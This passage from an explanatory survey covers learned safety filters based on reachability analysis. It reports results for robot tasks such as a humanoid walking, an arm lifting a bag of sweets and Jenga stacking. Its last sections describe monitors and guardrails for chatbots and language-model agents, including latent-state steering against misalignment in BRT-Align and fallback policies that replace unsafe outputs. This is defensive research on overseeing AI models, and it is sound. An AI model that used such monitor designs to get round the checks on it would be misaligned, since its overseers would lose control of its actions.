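where $D$ is the largest distance between any two actions. As $\lambda$ grows, the filter approaches the least harmful action, as RCRL's objective requires for unsafe starting states. The bound weakens as the number of controls grows. If 29 commands each range from −1 to 1, $D^2$ is 116, and even $\lambda = 1{,}000$ allows a difference of 0.116. It also assumes a perfectly trained filter.

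The first test used a double integrator that earned more reward the closer it came to positions outside its limits. RCRL's results varied widely across its three training runs, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be due to the unstable interaction between policy and multiplier. FAITH had no violations from safe starting states, and its return of −220.6 was close to the exact solution's −219.4. From the 350 unsafe starting states among 4,096, FAITH and a simple penalty with a weight of 100 both kept the average peak violation as low as the exact solution did. In a Safety Gym task in which a car drives in circles, FAITH again had no violations, while every baseline had some.

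The larger test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep its whole body out of a protected region, such as the space around a person. In one task it walked at a given velocity, and in the other it was also pushed at the start. The baseline was a barrier function for a model that treats the robot as a point with a controllable velocity. The barrier function's parameter $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot may approach the region.

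| Controller | Walking, safe runs | Walking, return | Pushed, safe runs | Pushed, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier function, $\alpha = 0$ | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier function, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 |
| Barrier function, $\alpha = 1$ | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

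In the walking task, FAITH failed in about 2 of 4,096 runs and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The barrier function with $\alpha = 1$ earned the same return with about 12 failures. When the robot was pushed, FAITH was safest by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. It also earned much less reward because it often let the robot lose its balance and fall away from the protected region, which did not count as a failure. The researchers left RCRL out of the humanoid tests, saying the omitted baselines performed poorly, but gave no figures. They also showed the controller on a real humanoid without measuring how often it succeeded.

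FAITH's filter can be reused, unlike RCRL's $V^\pi$. When Zhang and colleagues froze a trained filter and trained a new task policy behind it, 99.98% of runs on the double integrator and all runs in the car task were safe. The filter has no formal guarantee because the discount, the finite $\lambda$ and learning errors all affect it. On the double integrator, reducing the maximum $\lambda$ to a quarter of its normal value cut the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%.

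## Safety filters for camera images and language models

The methods described so far use a constraint function $h$ that an engineer can write down, such as the distance to a wall. Even the racing critic with 16,390 inputs received a finished map of the track and measurements of the car's motion. Suppose a robot arm must pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any, using only two cameras and its joint sensors. No short list of numbers describes a soft bag and the sweets hidden inside it. Nobody has equations for how the bag folds as the arm lifts it, and no formula turns an image into a distance from a spill. But anyone can see from the table whether sweets have spilled. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used such judgements to build a safety filter.

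### Reachability inside a learned model

Their method learns a replacement for each missing input from recordings:

1. Record images and actions from many runs, including some that end in failure.
2. Train a world model on the recordings. Its encoder compresses the images into a latent state $z$, a list of numbers that have no individual meaning. Its transition model predicts the next latent state $z'$ from $z$ and an action, so it takes the place of the dynamics $f$.
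3. Label the recorded images as safe or failed, and train a classifier $h(z)$ on the labels.
4. Train a safety critic and a fallback policy inside the world model. Each practice run starts from a recorded image and continues with predicted latent states, so this step causes no further failures on the robot.
5. At runtime, encode the current images and predict the next latent state for the proposed action. If its safety value is above a threshold, apply the fallback policy's action.

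In the sign convention used here, the classifier learns by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max\{0,\ \delta + h(z)\} \;+\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed}} \max\{0,\ \delta - h(z)\}$$

Training pushes $h$ below $-\delta$ for safe images and above $\delta$ for failures. The margin $\delta$ prevents the trivial solution $h = 0$ everywhere. If training succeeds, $h$ has the right sign, but its size doesn't measure a distance, so the size of $V$ has no physical meaning either.

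The critic then learns from the same discounted backup as before, with latent states in place of real ones. The latent state had 544 numbers in the simulated car test and 98,304 in the test with the bag, far too many for a grid.

### What survives of the proof

The induction behind the safety filter applies to latent states as well as to positions and speeds. If a critic solved the undiscounted recursion exactly for a deterministic world model, the filter would keep the predicted latent states in the learned safe set forever, whatever the task policy.

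The analysis now applies to the real robot only if we assume that each predicted latent state matches the encoding of the images the cameras record next, and that the classifier gives a positive value whenever a real failure occurs. The second assumption can't hold if the failure is out of view. Nakamura and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee for their implementation, because the world model, the classifier and the critic can all be wrong.

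Randomness weakens the guarantee even inside the world model. Some of these models predict a range of possible next states, and the backup averages $V$ over them, which has the same drawback as averaging over random gusts. The paper mentions taking the worst of several sampled predictions instead.

### Blocks and sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with a known answer. A simulated car moving at constant speed had to steer around a round obstacle, and the filter received only an image and the car's heading. It classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a critic that received the car's exact position. Its fallback policy avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states where that was possible.

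In the next test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a filter that prevented any contact would have made the task impossible. In one recorded failure, the critic's value became unsafe at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, and the classifier reported a violation at step 28, when they had fallen.

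The comparison below includes a critic based on a constrained Markov decision process. The critic estimates the discounted risk of a violation and intervenes when the estimate exceeds a chosen limit.

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
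| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers 50 runs, so chance could explain part of the drop from 18 failures to 10. The results show much more clearly that the risk critic is sensitive to its limit.

For the real bag of sweets, the researchers recorded 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 with random actions, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills. They labelled the images by hand. They deliberately trained an unsafe task policy on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. Without the seal, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The same filter also worked when a person operated the arm remotely, and it did not interfere with a policy that had learned to lift the bag properly.

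The filter still worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but that the transition model had not learned how they move.

### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

A world model can make confident predictions about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a model trained without any images of a simulated car entering a forbidden region. When the researchers used the model to predict such a drive, the predicted car jumped out of the region to a safe place. A critic trained on this prediction learns that driving into the region is harmless.

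Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar doesn't help, because the false prediction looks like an ordinary safe state. Seo and colleagues instead check whether the model has enough data about the transition, meaning the current latent state together with the action. They train several networks to predict the next latent state, each as a normal distribution, and measure their disagreement:

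$$u = H(\text{average of the predicted distributions}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each distribution})$$

$H$ is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero, even though the outcome is random. If they predict different outcomes, the combined distribution is wider than the individual ones and $u$ is large, which indicates missing data.

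The filter adds $u$ to the latent state and uses a new constraint function:

$$\tilde h = \max\{h(z),\ \kappa\,(u - \varepsilon)\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. A transition with $u$ above $\varepsilon$ now counts as a failure. The reachability calculation also extends this caution backward in time, so the filter avoids states from which the robot could no longer stay in familiar territory.

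Conformal prediction sets the threshold $\varepsilon$ using recordings kept out of training. With a chosen probability, at least a chosen share of the transitions in a new trajectory of the same kind will stay below it. This limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar transition. In a car test where the training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of unsafe states. Raising $\varepsilon$ by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

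Seo and colleagues then simulated an arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

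The method in the last row doesn't distinguish missing data from ordinary randomness. It had slightly fewer failures but left far more tasks unfinished. In Jenga tests on a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The disagreement filter prevented more collapses than the filter for known failures.

Networks trained on the same data can make the same error, so low disagreement among them doesn't prove that a prediction is right. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing outside the training data, such as a new visual distraction, appears during operation.

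### Constraints in words

A filter trained to prevent spills has to be retrained if the owner also wants the robot to avoid a wine bottle. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) give the critic the constraint as text, such as "avoid the milk box". The encoder of an existing robot model combines this text with the camera images and joint readings into one latent state, so the same scene can have different safety values under different instructions.

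This critic trains in a simulator, unlike the filter for the bag of sweets. The simulator calculates $h$ from the true distances, so the experiments don't test a learned world model or a learned failure classifier.

In a task where the arm moved a block past the named objects, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76% to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, the share of runs with a collision fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. Better vision would not solve the whole problem, because a version that received the exact object positions still collided in 46% of runs in the first task and 48% in the second.

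The filter responded to the text instruction. In the first task, when the task controller steered the arm towards an object, the arm touched the object in 74% of runs if the instruction didn't mention it and in 26% if the instruction named it as an obstacle. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the collision rate for named obstacles doubled to 52%.

Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether eleven vision-language models, which accept both images and text, could detect violations of a written constraint in images. Such a model could replace the hand-written $h$. The most accurate one, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95.2% of the images without a violation but detected only 56.4% of the violations. Several others labelled almost every image as safe. Newer models may do better, but a classifier that misses almost half of all failures would train the critic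 to rate many dangerous states as safe.

### One filter for several robots

A hand movement that is safe for one robot can make another robot's elbow hit a shelf. *CrossSafe* trains one critic and one fallback policy for several two-armed robots. It describes each robot as a sequence of moving links, each with a position, orientation and speed, so the same networks can control arms with different numbers of joints.

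The researchers simulated five robots on five tasks, with an obstacle in the robot's path. They trained the filter on four robots at a time and tested it on all five. The table shows the share of runs with a collision.

| Robot | No filter | Filter trained on this robot and others | Filter trained only on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
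| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Average | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

The filter made four of the five robots safer without being trained on them, but it made the Piper slightly less safe. Two robots had fewer collisions with a filter that had never been trained on them than with one that had, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs. The Franka-Panda has seven joints per arm and the others have six, so its small improvement shows that the fallback policy can at least operate an arm with an extra joint.

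The critic's discount factor and the filter's speed would both matter on real hardware. The discount factor was 0.9, which in the earlier example hides a crash seven steps away, or 0.28 seconds at the 25 steps per second used here. Each filter decision took about 73 milliseconds, longer than the 40 milliseconds between steps.

### Three velocity commands instead of 29 joints

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) describes a filter for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.3 metres tall with 29 joints. The filter changes only the commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. A separate walking controller converts these commands into joint movements.

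A filter at joint level would have to account for at least 29 angles and 29 speeds, plus the position and motion of the body. With the walking controller, the robot behaves roughly like a slow vehicle on a flat floor. Whether it can avoid an obstacle then depends mainly on the obstacle's relative position and the robot's current motion, and the fallback policy has to choose only three numbers. The critic still receives features from a camera, a laser scanner or both, so its input is larger than this simplified model would require.

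The constraint function was 1 metre minus the distance to the nearest obstacle. It did not cover falls, strained joints or collisions between the robot's limbs, and the filter had no direct control over any of them. If the robot trips, a command to walk backward may be useless or make the fall worse. The walking controller is also part of the dynamics $f$, so replacing it can invalidate the critic.

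This happened when the filter moved from simulation to the real robot, which used the manufacturer's own walking controller and had sensors that behaved differently. Li then trained the filters further on 157 trajectories recorded on the real robot. The table shows how often the robot collided with an obstacle.

| Sensors used by the filter | Simulation | Real robot, before further training | Real robot, after further training |
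|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Camera | 30% | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Laser scanner | 20% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Both | 18% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The camera filter's performance dropped the most in the transfer to real-world tests. These tests used one type of obstacle, a blue bin, placed close to the robot's straight path. Versions that used a world model to predict the next latent state before each decision performed about the same overall.

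### A conversation as a game

The latent approach can also be applied to systems without cameras or motors. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes using it to filter the output of generative AI. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. The reply "take a bowl" causes no immediate harm, but the child may take a metal bowl and later put it in the microwave. A filter that looked ahead would change the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

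Here the latent state $z$ is the AI system's internal representation of the conversation, the action $a$ is its next output, and the disturbance is the person's response $b$. The safety value function satisfies the usual recursion, with $b$ limited to $B(z)$, the set of responses the designers consider possible in that situation. The filter doesn't require a probability for each response.

The choice of $B(z)$ matters as much as the limit on gusts did for the puck. If the set includes everything a person could physically do, such as microwaving metal after a clear warning, there may be no safe reply and the safe set may be empty. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore suggest that designers can exclude reckless behaviour by people who understand the consequences, although the guarantee then no longer covers that behaviour.

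Their theorem extends the filter's proof to this setting. If the conversation starts in a state that the monitor accepts, and the person's responses stay within $B(z)$, the system never enters its failure set, whatever the task policy proposes. Any fallback policy can be used, provided the monitor correctly predicts whether that policy would keep the system safe after each proposed output.

The theorem applies to failures as the AI system represents them. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot may have no sign that a remark has seriously hurt someone. The definition of failure could come from designers' rules, a model's common-sense knowledge, a user's direct statements, such as mentioning an allergy, or needs inferred over time. Any of these can miss a real harm. Because learned components approximate $V$ and the possible responses, Bajcsy and Fisac expect only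 statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and these may not cover very rare catastrophes.

### Guardrails for language-model agents

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies a filter inside a language model while it generates text. The method, called BRT-Align, leaves the model's latent state unchanged while the safety value is on the safe side of a threshold. Otherwise it samples small changes to the latent state and adds the one with the best safety value. This requires no change to the model's weights. But the changes are limited in size, and there may be no change within the limit that leads back to safety. A system could then stop generating text or ask a person to take over.

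Refusing to act can be unsafe when a model controls a system. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that an AI driver can cause a crash by refusing to steer as its car approaches an obstacle. Most guardrails block outputs they classify as harmful but don't provide a safe alternative. Pandya and colleagues train a monitor and a fallback policy together, so the guardrail can replace a dangerous output with a safer one.

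They define failure by its consequences in the world, not by the wording of the output. For a shopping agent, $h$ can be the minimum balance the user needs minus the actual balance. Suppose the user has 1,000 dollars, needs to keep 800, and the agent signs up for a free trial that will later cost 300. The balance has not changed, so $h$ is still −200. If the agent can't cancel the trial and no money comes in, $V$ is already +100.

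The guardrail takes a text description of the situation as input and learns from the discounted backup over many steps of simulated interaction. Pandya and colleagues tested it in simulations of driving a car, shopping online, and advising a human driver. It identified unsafe actions more accurately than guardrails trained on text labels or on the immediate result of an action, and it prevented failures such as collisions and bankruptcy without reducing task performance. The same guardrail can supervise different language models without access to their weights, so the filter and the task policy remain separate in this setting too.

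The training target used here does not keep the worst-case protection of Bajcsy and Fisac's recursion. The recursion takes the maximum over a person's possible responses, while the training target averages over what happens next. A rare but dangerous reaction to a piece of driving advice may therefore have little effect on the learned safety value.
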